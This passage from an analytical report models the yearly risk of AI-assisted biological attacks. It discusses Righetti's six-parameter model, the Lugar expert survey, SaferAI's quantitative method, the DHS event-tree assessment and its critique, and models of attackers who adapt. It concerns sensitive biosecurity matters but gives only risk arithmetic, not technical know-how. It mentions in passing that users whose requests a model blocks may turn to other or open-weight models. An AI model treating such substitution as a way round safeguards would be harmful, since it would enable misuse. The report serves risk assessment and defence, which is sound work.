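- **If practical skill is the barrier,** written advice might raise the chance of success only from 5% to 6%, say, and the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.12%. Laboratory automation could matter much more.
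- **If Brent and McKelvey are right,** good guidance might raise the chance of success to 25%, which would bring the risk to 0.5%, the fivefold rise this section began with.

These figures are invented to illustrate a real difference in direction. The explanations also interact. Righetti notes that people rarely attempt epidemic terrorism partly because it is difficult, so a model that made the work easier could increase attempts as well as successes.

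Brent and McKelvey's evidence does not establish a 25% chance of success. The Norwegian case is a single success in chemistry, chosen after the fact, and accurate instructions do not show that a novice could carry them out. The trial in which AI gave novices no clear advantage also fits the practical-skill view, though it used older models. But the argument that attackers have little interest in biological weapons is also incomplete. It rests on the assumption that they want control over the outcome, and the ministry is most worried about people who don't. Olvera acknowledges that new kinds of actors or automated laboratories could change her assessment.

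It would help to know how many people could already misuse viral genomes without AI. Two experts gave Olvera estimates of how many Americans have the necessary skills and access. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, and perhaps up to three times as many with the private sector included. Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one laboratory stage is and whether colleagues would notice the work.

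That gap affects what the ministry can infer from the absence of attacks. Suppose 10,000 capable people had gone 25 years without starting an epidemic. Over those 250,000 person-years, the same three-over-*n* rule gives an upper bound of 1.2 attacks per 100,000 capable people a year. With only 50 capable people, the bound is 240 per 100,000, which is too high for the ministry to learn much about motive. Even the smaller bound would allow up to 12 attacks a year if AI gave a million more people the same ability.

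### What experts said in 2005

Since history leaves so much open, the obvious alternative is to ask experts. The best-known attempt is *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), for which the American senator Richard Lugar sent questions to 132 specialists in late 2004 and early 2005 and got 85 replies. He asked about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks separately, then wrote that the responses suggested a combined risk "as high as 50%" over five years and 70% over ten. People often cite the 50% figure, and Righetti's literature review describes it as the experts' estimate, although Lugar never asked them for a combined risk.

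| Attack asked about | Median, 5 years | Average, 5 years | Median, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion, by any attacker | 10% | 16.4% | 20% |
| Major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 10% | 19.7% | 20% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 15% | 20.1% | 15% |
| Radiological terrorist attack affecting a major part of a city | 25% | 27.1% | 40% |

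Lugar did not explain how he reached the combined figures. He warned that the risks were not independent, so multiplying them would be wrong. Yet combining the median estimates as if the risks were independent gives 48% and 67%, close enough to his 50% and 70% to suggest that he may have done this.

*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) checked the survey against events, found that none of the attacks had happened since 2005, and rated the survey's predictive ability as poor. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) is harsher and puts "informed" in quotation marks when it describes the respondents.

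The surveyed experts' combined estimate was probably too high, because if there were a 50% chance of an attack in every five-year period, four periods in a row without one would have a probability of only about 6%. At the biological median of 10%, the same run has a probability of 66%, so it is little evidence that the experts overestimated the biological risk. The survey also never defined "numerous", so the ministry couldn't use the biological answers for its own floor of 1,000 deaths even if it trusted them.

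The way people answered gives better reasons for doubt. The median for a chemical attack was 15% over five years and still 15% over ten, which makes sense only if the second five years carried almost no risk. Booker and colleagues also found that about 12% of all the probability answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in the bands on either side. They infer that many people wrote 50%, and some of them may have meant "I don't know". Lugar had also picked specialists whose opinions he valued, to draw attention to the spread of weapons, and said the survey was not a scientific poll.

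Booker and colleagues recommend asking experts for a range and their reasoning as well as a single number. For the ministry, the most useful reasoning would cover the likelihood of an attempt and the likelihood of success separately, because two experts who both answer "0.1%" may disagree completely about how AI would change that figure.

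## Building the risk model and filling in its numbers

The invented ministry's model has only two inputs, the number of attempts and the chance that one succeeds. If a trial found that AI helps science graduates with laboratory work, the ministry would have no obvious way to decide how much to raise its 5% estimate. Righetti's model splits the risk into six parameters, which makes it easier to see which number a piece of evidence should change.

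The model covers attacks with an engineered virus by up to five people who take no direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years, which is ten times the ministry's floor. Yearly deaths are the product of six numbers: the number of people, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share of those who would also succeed outside the laboratory, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release causes an epidemic, and the deaths in such an epidemic.

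### The six parameters

Righetti divides potential attackers into three groups by education, counting only those who could afford the equipment. Starting from American statistics on degrees and wealth, he estimates that worldwide there are about 150,000 people with a PhD in laboratory biology, 20 million with a first degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" from here on), and 200 million others.

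Laboratory success means making a known virus in a working laboratory where nobody interferes. The specialists he interviewed disagreed widely about who could do this. Some thought most novices could manage with online resources and courses, while others thought even a PhD biologist would struggle outside their own specialty. He settled on 20% for PhDs, 1% for science graduates and 0.1% for others (0.05% in one of his tables).

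The risk estimate depends heavily on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that of those willing to spend a month on an attack, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. In a survey he drew on, the median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after a year. Combining these, he finds that 63% of successes would come from people who persist for at least a year. An AI model would therefore have to get ordinary novices through the work in three to six months to make a large difference.

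The report describes the third parameter in two opposite ways. The summary table labels it the share who "would still be caught or stopped", and gives 67% for PhDs and 33% for the other groups. But the chapter that derives it defines it as the share who, having succeeded in the laboratory, would also overcome obstacles outside it, such as the need to avoid the police. That chapter gives 65% for PhDs and 26% for the others. Righetti gives PhDs the higher figure because they could more easily pass their work off as legitimate, which makes sense only if the parameter is a success rate.

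It is also conditional. Several reviewers pointed out that anyone who had completed the laboratory work would probably be unusually capable or determined, and so more likely than average to complete the remaining steps. Righetti raised his figures for novices to allow for this.

He sets the rate of people willing to try at 0.3 per million a year among PhDs, 0.03 among science graduates and 0.01 among others. By comparison, publicly listed attempts to assassinate a US president have averaged about 0.08 per million Americans a year. If his rates applied to everyone in the three groups, capable or not, there would be more than two attempts a year worldwide, or about 80 in three decades. The database of attacks and plots that he consulted lists at most a few dozen cases of individuals seeking biological agents of any kind. Either many attempts never become public, or capable people try more often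 than the rest of their group, or the rates are too high.

The last two parameters are the same for every group. Righetti gives a release a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, based on a 40% chance that any known design could do so, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one that can, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. These three figures multiply to 16%, not 20%. His central figure of 2.5 million deaths comes from natural epidemics. Most of the averages he found lie between 1 million and 4.5 million, but excluding the rare epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

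### Two thresholds and the arithmetic

To add AI to the risk model, Righetti defines two capability thresholds by the results a randomised trial would have to show. A model is an "AI Lab Coach" if access to it raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a known virus in a laboratory within three months. It is an "AI Ops Coach" if science graduates who use it for two weeks can write attack plans that a panel appointed by the US national security community gives an average score of 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored about 3.5.

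The table shows his inputs without AI and with a model that has crossed both thresholds but has no safeguards. It uses the success rates from his chapter.

| | PhD biologists | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Success outside the laboratory | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Capable people | 19,500 → 39,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
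| Would try in a year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Releases per year | 0.0059 → 0.0117 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

Without AI, the three groups together would release a virus about 0.008 times a year, or once in 125 years. If each release has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.16%. With AI, releases rise to 0.056 a year and the risk to 1.1%. PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk without AI but only a fifth of the risk with AI, and science graduates account for most of the latter. The number of capable people rises about ninefold but the risk only sevenfold, because the newly capable people are less likely to try than the PhDs.

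Reading the summary table's 67% and 33% as success rates gives a baseline risk of 0.17% and an AI-assisted risk of 1.4%. Taking the "caught or stopped" label literally gives an AI-assisted risk of 2.4%, but the mistake is easy to miss because the baseline is the same. At one point in the chapter, Righetti also gives 50% as the success rate for novices, which would make the AI-assisted risk about 2%. Until he clarifies this parameter, the difference between 1% and 2% is too uncertain to rely on.

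A trial would measure only part of the increase in risk. If laboratory success among science graduates rose from 1% to 11% and nothing else changed, the yearly risk would rise from 0.16% to 0.47%. Righetti also assumes that the model would double the success rate of PhDs and raise that of others tenfold, which brings the risk to 0.68%. He then assumes that more science graduates and others would try once success became more likely, which brings it to 1.1%. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they account for about two thirds of the increase, and the threshold trials would test neither.

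Even the estimate of the direct effect may be too high. The trial would give every participant three months, but by Righetti's own estimate only a third of attackers who start in earnest would last that long. A gain of ten percentage points in the trial might therefore be closer to three among real attackers, unless the AI model also shortened the work or kept people from giving up.

Crossing the "Ops Coach" threshold doesn't change the 26%, because Righetti assumes that better planning would roughly cancel out the lower average ability of the people who now get through the laboratory stage.

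### From single numbers to a range

Righetti's published figures are slightly lower, at 0.15% and 1.05%, because he used Monte Carlo simulation, which carries uncertainty through a calculation. A computer picks a value for each parameter at random from its plausible range, multiplies the values together and records the result. Righetti's simulation repeated this 100,000 times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% credible interval is the range left after removing the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results. For the AI-assisted case, that interval is 0.15% to about 13%.

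Multiplying single values does not necessarily give the median. Some of Righetti's single values are above the geometric midpoints of their ranges. For example, he uses 1% for laboratory success among science graduates, but the geometric midpoint of his range, 0.1% to 4%, is about 0.6%. He also adds three groups together, and the median of a sum generally differs from the sum of the medians.

The gap between the median and the average matters more. Suppose the ministry thinks attempts are equally likely to be 0.005, 0.02 or 0.08 a year, and the chance of success equally likely to be 1%, 5% or 25%. Multiplying each attempt rate by each chance of success gives nine possible results. Their median is 0.1%, the ministry's existing baseline, but their average is 0.36%, because the highest attempt rate combined with the highest chance of success gives 2%. If the nine cases are equally likely, the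 chance of a successful attack next year is 0.36%, and the ministry should use that figure when it weighs costs against benefits.

Righetti's ranges are also wide enough to put the average well above the median. If his results roughly follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail, his average baseline is about 0.35% a year, more than twice the median. The expected deaths he reports, 2,000 a year without AI and 14,000 with it, also appear to be medians, and the averages would be about four times as high.

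Most of the spread in the yearly probability comes from willingness to attack. Among PhDs, the range for willingness runs from 0.03 to 3 per million, a factor of 100. The ranges for the number of PhDs and their laboratory success each span a factor of 10, and the range for the chance of an epidemic spans a factor of 4. On a logarithmic scale, willingness contributes about 60% of the variance for this group. The range for deaths also spans a factor of 100, so it adds as much uncertainty to expected deaths as willingness does. No test of an AI model can narrow either range. For science graduates, the range for laboratory success spans a factor of 40, and a good trial would help narrow it.

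### What the reviewers thought

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti asked each to spend about five hours on it. They gave a range for every parameter and then an overall estimate, which could differ from what their own parameters implied. Their combined median was 0.1% a year without AI (90% interval 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with it (0.1% to 3.3%).

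That is close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers had read his draft and his reasoning before answering, so they may have anchored on his numbers. The medians also hide disagreement, since some reviewers gave ranges that did not overlap. The reviewers expected AI to help much less at the laboratory stage than Righetti did. Their median estimate of the number of capable people rose from 75,000 to 350,000, while his rose from 89,000 to 981,000.

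### SaferAI's method

Righetti built his model for one threat, while SaferAI has tried to develop a general method. Its researchers Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that developers too often treat a capability score as the output of a risk model when it is an input. SaferAI set out the steps of its method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) and applied them to hacking in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025).

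| Step | In the cyber demonstration | What the ministry could do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose scenarios | Nine combinations of attacker, target and method | Use its existing threat models |
| Split them into factors | Number of attackers, attempts by each, success at each stage, damage | Use something like Righetti's six parameters |
| Estimate the baseline | Data mostly from before 2024, with expert review | Combine historical comparisons with expert judgment |
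| Choose indicators | Two sets of hacking tasks | Use virology tests and laboratory trials |
| Estimate the effect of AI | Structured questions to nine experts | Question a panel with a wider range of expertise |
| Combine the estimates | Bayesian network and Monte Carlo simulation | Do the same, or use a simple product |

A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked quantities in which the probability of each quantity depends on the ones that lead to it. If a new AI model solves harder hacking tasks, the user enters its score, and the network updates the probability of every attack stage that depends on that score.

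Experts estimate how a model's score relates to an attacker's chance of completing each stage. SaferAI, for instance, asked them how likely a given attacker would be to complete a given stage with an AI model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. It followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert studies the question and gives a best guess, a lower and an upper bound, and their confidence that the truth lies between the bounds. The group then discusses its differences, led in SaferAI's study by superforecasters, and everyone estimates again before the organisers combine the answers.

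Getting expert estimates for one scenario cost SaferAI $10,000 and took eight weeks, so it used language models in place of experts for the others. On the scenario where it had both, the language models gave probabilities similar to the experts' but lower estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage. That would be a serious weakness in a biological estimate, because the number of people who attempt an attack is already the least certain input.

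SaferAI's precedent is nuclear safety. Until the 1960s, American regulators assumed that physical barriers would contain any reactor accident. Experts then recognised that a core meltdown in a large reactor could breach them, so regulators had to show that such accidents were sufficiently unlikely. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic attempt to calculate the probabilities. It found that much of the risk came from seemingly minor faults, not the dramatic failures that regulators had concentrated on. Critics attacked the report, and in 1979 the commission withdrew its support for some of its findings. But the Three Mile Island accident that year began with the kind of minor faults the report had described. The commission's benchmark is now less than one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years.

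The comparison with engineering supports writing assumptions down even when the first numbers are poor. It gives less reason to trust the numbers, because misuse is harder to count than valve failures and the people attempting it can change their plans.

SaferAI says it is applying the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but its published demonstration covers only cyber attacks. A biological version will be harder to build. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that biosecurity experts must reason about attacks that have never happened, without the decades of records of breaches and software flaws that cyber experts can draw on. The paper recommends training panellists to give well-calibrated probabilities, and including biological-weapons experts, biodefence practitioners and people who can interpret test scores on the panels.

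Secrecy is another difficulty, because SaferAI's main argument for explicit models is that outsiders can check every assumption. Righetti published less about the chance of an epidemic than about his other parameters, since the details could help an attacker. Modelers who broke a biological attack into as many stages as SaferAI's cyber models do would have to withhold even more of their reasoning, and outsiders could check less of it.

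### Many narrow questions or one direct question

People who estimate risk disagree about whether to split it into parts. The alternative is to show experts everything known about an AI model and ask them directly how much harm it will cause in a year.

SaferAI says its experts found narrow questions easier to reason about and agreed on them more readily. Studies from the 1980s and 1990s also found that splitting a question into parts improves estimates, although SaferAI accepts that those findings may not apply to this kind of model. Splitting also shows where the risk comes from. In the cyber demonstration, gaining higher privileges on a computer was a bigger obstacle than moving between machines for attackers without AI, while moving between machines was the bigger obstacle for attackers with the AI of late 2025. Defenders could use that finding, which a single figure for total damage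 would not have shown.

Critics reply that multiplying fixed inputs ignores how the inputs affect one another. If attacks become profitable, more people will attempt them, and if losses mount, defenders will spend more on protection. An expert asked directly for the total can allow for both effects. The critics also distrust easy agreement on narrow questions. If experts accept every input but still disagree about the total, they must disagree with the structure the organisers chose, and a single published result does not show this. SaferAI answers that experts asked a broad question may each picture a different scenario, so some of their disagreement may be misunderstanding.

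The ministry's invented figures show how much assuming independence can change the average. The nine products, which pair every number of attempts with every chance of success, average 0.36%. If people instead try more often when success is more likely, low goes with low, middle with middle and high with high. Only three products remain, and they average 0.70%. The middle value is still 0.1%, so a ministry that published only its median would not notice that the average had nearly doubled.

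Righetti's model shows the same effect. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' laboratory success rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 a year if only their willingness to attack rises, to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. A model that kept willingness fixed would not capture this combined effect, which is presumably why Righetti raised willingness by hand in his AI-assisted case.

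The critics are right about rigid products, but a model can be more flexible. Touzet and colleagues recommend modelling dependencies explicitly and discuss tools such as copulas, functions that describe how uncertain quantities vary together. SaferAI left copulas out of its cyber models because they need extra numbers that experts would also have to guess. Righetti's approach of adjusting a few parameters and explaining why is cruder, but a reader can see each adjustment and undo it.

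Direct questions can go wrong too. A model with a yearly rate would have prevented the inconsistent answers about chemical attacks in Lugar's survey.

Detailed models and direct estimates have so far given similar increases in biological risk. Righetti's model gives a sevenfold rise, and his reviewers' overall judgments give a sixfold rise. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert's direct estimate for a somewhat different outcome rose fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5% a year. But these results are not independent, because Righetti took some of his inputs from the institute's survey and recruited his five superforecasters from its participants. SaferAI hasn't run a proper comparison either, though it hopes to use direct estimates to check its detailed models.

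The ministry could run a small comparison itself by asking experts for the total risk before they see its model, and for the parameters afterwards. If an expert's direct answer is 1% and their parameters multiply to 0.1%, the ministry should ask what the model has left out before it changes any number, rather than simply average the two.

### Why an expert survey gives 12%

In July 2026, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported a "one-in-five chance" that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. An official who had just read Righetti's 0.15% figure might conclude that one of the two numbers was far off.

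The figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. They questioned 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. For "weapons and cyberattacks", the experts' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 21% if organisations and governments added no new measures against AI risks, and 12% if they made practical, cost-effective efforts.

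Part of the gap comes from comparing different time periods. A constant risk of about 2.5% a year adds up to 12% over five years, and one of about 4.6% a year adds up to 21%. Righetti's 0.15% assumes no AI help, so it is fairer to compare the survey figures with his 1.05% for a capable model without safeguards. After both adjustments, the survey figures are about two to four times as high as his, rather than a hundred times.

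The definitions could easily explain the rest. The survey category includes biological, chemical, cyber and autonomous weapons, and explosives. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy, so a cyber attack that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody would count. Axios's summary leaves this out, and a reader could easily mistake the figure for the chance of millions of deaths.

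Saeri and colleagues also report averages across experts, which a few high answers can pull up. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 50%, the average is 5.9% but the median is 1%. The format may have raised the answers too. Experts spread their probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, so an expert who had no idea and spread it evenly would put 20% on catastrophe. The average probability given to catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, even with practical efforts to reduce them, which suggests experts found it hard to express very small probabilities on this scale.

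The paper describes the figures as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warns that they are hard to compare with forecasts from tournaments. Those tournaments put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but under a far stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

The survey is good evidence that AI experts rank weapons and cyber attacks among the most serious risks from AI. The ministry can't use the 12% to check its own biological estimate, because nobody asked the experts how much of that figure was biological.

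## Modelling deliberate attackers who choose and adapt

The formula multiplies a large population by a very small yearly rate of attempts, which suits lone attackers. Righetti says that misuse by states needs separate analysis, and the formula also fits terrorist organisations badly. The invented ministry guessed 0.1% a year for larger organisations and 0.2% for state programmes, and it needs a different calculation for each.

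### Populations, groups and states

Suppose the ministry's 0.02 attempts a year by lone attackers and very small groups come from a million people with some scientific training, each with a yearly chance of 2 in 100 million of making a serious attempt. When many people each have a tiny, independent chance of acting, the number of attempts follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the average, so the ministry needs no information about any particular person. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is 1 − e^(−0.02), or 1.98%, and the chance of two or more is about 0.02%. If AI gave another million people the same ability and they were equally willing, the average number of attempts would double.

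There are too few larger organisations to model with an average rate. Suppose ten have the money and members to attempt a biological attack. Nine have little interest in biological weapons, and each adds 0.001% to the yearly chance of a successful attack. The tenth is willing to cause mass casualties, as Aum Shinrikyo was, and has a 1% chance of attempting an attack in a given year and a 9% chance of success if it does. It adds 0.09%, so the total is just under 0.1%. An average rate per group would hide that arresting the tenth group's leaders could remove about nine tenths of the risk. An eleventh group might add almost nothing or double the total, depending on its aims. The ministry should therefore keep a list of groups and review the aims, money and members of each.

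State programmes depend on a few decisions, such as whether to start a programme and whether to use what it produces. Governments make these decisions rarely and in secret, so counting past cases does not give a useful frequency. The ministry can instead ask intelligence analysts how likely certain circumstances are and what a state would do in each. Suppose that, from their judgment of particular governments, the analysts put the chance of a major war at 2% a year, the chance of a mass-casualty attack in such a war at 7.5%, and the chance of an attack in a year without one at 0.05%. These give the ministry's 0.2%, three quarters of which comes from the possibility of war.

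### The American precedent

The main precedent for a standing estimate is the US Bioterrorism Risk Assessment. A 2004 presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years to guide biodefence spending. DHS completed its first assessment on 31 January 2006 and published the report that October, according to the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body that DHS then asked to review the work.

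The assessment used an event tree to rank 28 biological agents by risk. An event tree starts from one event and branches at each later one, so every complete path is a scenario. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the scenario's probability, and multiplying that by the deaths it would cause gives its contribution to the risk. Like SaferAI's method, this one came from nuclear safety.

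The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the council's report, explains how this worked in practice. The tree had 17 stages. The first was how often terrorists start an attack, and later stages covered their choices of target and agent, their preparations, and the authorities' chances to stop them. Each agent could in theory have up to 350 million paths, but many ended early, and the largest tree DHS reported had 192,928 scenarios. Experts, mostly from the contractor Battelle Memorial Institute, gave a range for each probability, and a Monte Carlo simulation then solved the tree 500 times. A typical scenario had a probability of about one in ten billion and would kill tens of thousands of people or more.

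### What the reviewers found

The council's committee objected most strongly to the way the tree handled terrorists' decisions. A terrorist may pick a target because the others are better protected, whereas a valve does not become more likely to fail because engineers have strengthened the one next to it. In the DHS assessment, experts set the probability of each choice in advance, so the probability that terrorists would choose an agent would have stayed the same even if researchers had discovered that it was far more effective than anyone thought. The National Research Council concluded that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

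*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), by Parnell, Borio and colleagues, all members of the committee, illustrated this with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Beforehand, experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to it choosing aircraft as the weapon. Multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because if terrorists might attack any of 1,000 targets, the small probabilities for each still add up to the full risk. The real danger is that experts spread their probabilities across many targets while attackers concentrate on the weakest one.

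The committee also found plain errors. One formula was meant to give the expected number of attacks when terrorists continue until the authorities stop them. If each further attack has a 90% chance of evading the authorities, the right answer is 10. The assessment's formula gave 1.25, and the proposed correction gave 91.

DHS had also rescaled its results so that the risks of all 28 agents added up to 1, without publishing the scaling factor. If new detectors and quarantine procedures had cut the expected deaths from every agent by two thirds, the published figures would not have changed. A ministry that published only an index of AI risk, without the underlying probabilities, would have the same problem.

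The committee's advice that DHS ask experts for single probabilities instead of ranges needs more caution. The committee reasoned that only the average of each range affects the final result, which is true if the errors at different stages are unrelated. In the ministry's earlier example, the average risk nearly doubled when attempts and success rose and fell together, even though the average of each input was the same.

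The committee unanimously advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults, and not to extend it to chemical or radioactive threats.

### What followed

DHS received a draft of the critique in January 2008 and responded in a technical review, DHS (2008). After the final report came out that September, DHS promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later updates, which left DHS to decide which ones qualified. DHS had meanwhile produced its 2008 update, but Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of its changes would alter the committee's verdict. Some risk analysts sided with DHS and disputed the claim that probabilities and event trees don't suit terrorism, although the committee had asked for other models in addition to event trees. By 2011 DHS had companion assessments for chemical terrorism and for radiological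 and nuclear terrorism, and all of them still used probabilistic risk assessment.

The results had limited influence on planning. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, found that DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk assessments since 2004. Yet GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) found that DHS had used them to directly inform only 2 of 12 response plans. In those two cases, planners thought the assessments were more accurate than their earlier assumptions.

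A later National Academies review pointed to the use of contractors as another weakness. Staff who don't do technical work themselves eventually lose the ability to judge contractors' competing claims or use the results. The ministry should therefore have at least one employee who can rerun its model and change the inputs.

### Ways to model an attacker who chooses

The committee proposed several alternatives, which a second chapter, the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, describes.

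In a red-team exercise, people play the attackers and try to win. The exercise is fairly cheap and can reveal weaknesses that planners have overlooked. But it doesn't produce a probability or show which defence is the best use of money, and the players may think more like government analysts than like terrorists. The committee recommended it partly to check the scenarios that other methods produce.

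A decision tree keeps the event tree's chance events, but the analyst assumes that the attacker always chooses the branch with the highest expected damage, rather than drawing one at random. Defender-attacker optimisation adds the government's choices. The government picks a set of defences it can afford, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack, and the government then uses what it has bought to limit the damage. The solution is the set of defences that makes the attacker's best option least harmful.

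Both methods assume that attackers want exactly what the government fears and are good at working out how to get it. The committee called the optimisation model very conservative, since an attacker with some other aim would do less damage. These assumptions may be acceptable for choosing defences, but when used to estimate the likelihood of harm, they overstate the competence of real attackers, many of whom have made poor choices.

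The committee's game-theory model draws many random versions of the costs and damages and counts how often each choice is best, so a threat that is nearly as bad as the worst one still gets some weight. In 2008 nobody knew how long this would take to compute for a problem of realistic size. Standard game theory also assumes common knowledge, roughly that each side knows the other's aims and options, and knows that the other knows its own. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* explains how *adversarial risk analysis*, a later hybrid, drops that assumption. This method is probably the best fit for the ministry, but someone still has to estimate what the attacker wants and believes.

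The committee told DHS to delete the stage for how often terrorists start an attack, which it called "a distracting embellishment". This leaves a larger gap for anyone who keeps a standing estimate, because a model without that stage can compare defences but can't produce a yearly probability. It would also miss any effect of AI on the number of attempts. The ministry could use a choice model to work out which route attackers take, and estimate separately how many attackers there are.

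### When attackers switch routes

Suppose the ministry's lone attackers can take either of two routes. Route A is easier, and 60% of attempts use it, with a 6% chance of success and 16,000 deaths on average. The other 40% use route B, with a 3.5% chance of success and 30,000 deaths. With 0.02 attempts a year in all, route A contributes 0.072% and route B 0.028%, which add up to the ministry's usual baseline of 0.1%. The government then closes route A completely.

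| Invented case | Yearly probability | Fall in probability | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes open | 0.100% | – | 20 |
| A closed, nobody switches to B | 0.028% | 72% | 8 |
| A closed, half switch | 0.049% | 51% | 15 |
| A closed, everyone switches | 0.070% | 30% | 21 |

Route A accounts for 72% of the risk, but closing it reduces the risk by that much only if everyone who would have used it gives up. If they all switch to route B, the probability of a successful attack falls by 30%, but expected deaths rise slightly because route B kills more people when it works.

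An event tree with fixed probabilities would give the 72% figure. A model in which attackers maximise deaths would give zero, because they would all be using route B already: an attempt by route B kills 1,050 people on average (3.5% of 30,000), compared with 960 for route A. Both answers are wrong if half the attackers switch, so the ministry needs to estimate the share who would switch.

There is good evidence that attackers look for weak points. The bombers of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 checked in their bag in Malta, on an airline with minimal security, and it reached the London flight through Frankfurt without another inspection. The National Academies also note that terrorists may turn from hijacking planes to bombing them when hijacking becomes harder. These examples don't show what share of attackers would switch. Switching takes time and new skills, and each delay gives the police another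 chance to catch them, so some attackers probably give up.

The same calculation applies to safeguards on AI. If one developer blocks dangerous biology questions, some users will try another developer's model or an open-weight one. Substitution can also increase biological risk. If AI made pathogen attacks easier, someone who would have built a bomb might use a pathogen instead. Biological attempts would then rise without any increase in the number of violent people.

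### What AI could change for each kind of attacker

For lone attackers, AI mainly increases the number of capable people, which is easy to include in the Poisson calculation. For organised groups, AI may reduce the number of specialists they have to recruit. Suppose a group needs five, and each has a 20% chance of refusing, quitting or going to the police. The chance that none of them does is 33%. If AI does the work of three, the chance rises to 64%, even though the other two are no more skilled than before.

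A bioengineering researcher writing in War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy publication, expects the team needed to produce a novel virus to keep shrinking. In 2022 about one in a thousand proteins designed to bind to a chosen target worked, too few for one person to make meaningful progress in a year. By 2025 about half worked, so a small team could make progress cheaply. The prediction about viruses is an extrapolation from protein design, and turning a design into a virus still takes a lot of skilled manual work. The researcher also argues that specialised biological tools matter more here than chatbots.

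States are harder to judge. A programme with its own specialists may gain little from a language model, and some biologists argue, according to the same article, that AI won't add anything to what the best human experts can do. But many governments have few or no such experts. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. This is weak evidence that the model would help them, but it means the ministry shouldn't enter zero.

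Even a well-staffed programme might gain speed or secrecy from AI. A programme with fewer people has fewer potential defectors, and faster work gives foreign intelligence services less time to notice it. If these advantages raised the chance of an attack during a major war from 7.5% to 10%, the ministry's yearly figure for states would rise from 0.2% to 0.25%. However, using a commercial model can reduce secrecy because the developer may see the work, which is how Anthropic came to disclose cases of possible state-linked research in 2026. An open-weight model on a government's own computers would avoid this.

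### When intent changes

The ministry's estimates can change a great deal without any change in AI, and no test of an AI model would detect the reason. If a diplomatic crisis raised the chance of a major war from 2% to 20% a year, the estimate for state programmes would rise from 0.2% to about 1.5%.

Imitation could have a similar effect on lone attackers. If each attempt inspires 0.5 further attempts on average, each original attempt leads to two in total, counting itself, by the same arithmetic as for an outbreak that dies out. The ministry's rate would then double from 0.02 to 0.04 a year. The attempts would also come in clusters, so the Poisson assumption of independence would fail when the danger was highest. There have been too few biological attacks to measure how strong imitation is.

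Publicity might also increase attempts by people who overestimate what AI can do for them. If news coverage prompted another 0.02 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, the yearly risk would rise from 0.1% to 0.12%. Attempts would double but the risk would rise by only a fifth, so counting foiled plots alone would greatly overstate the increase in risk.

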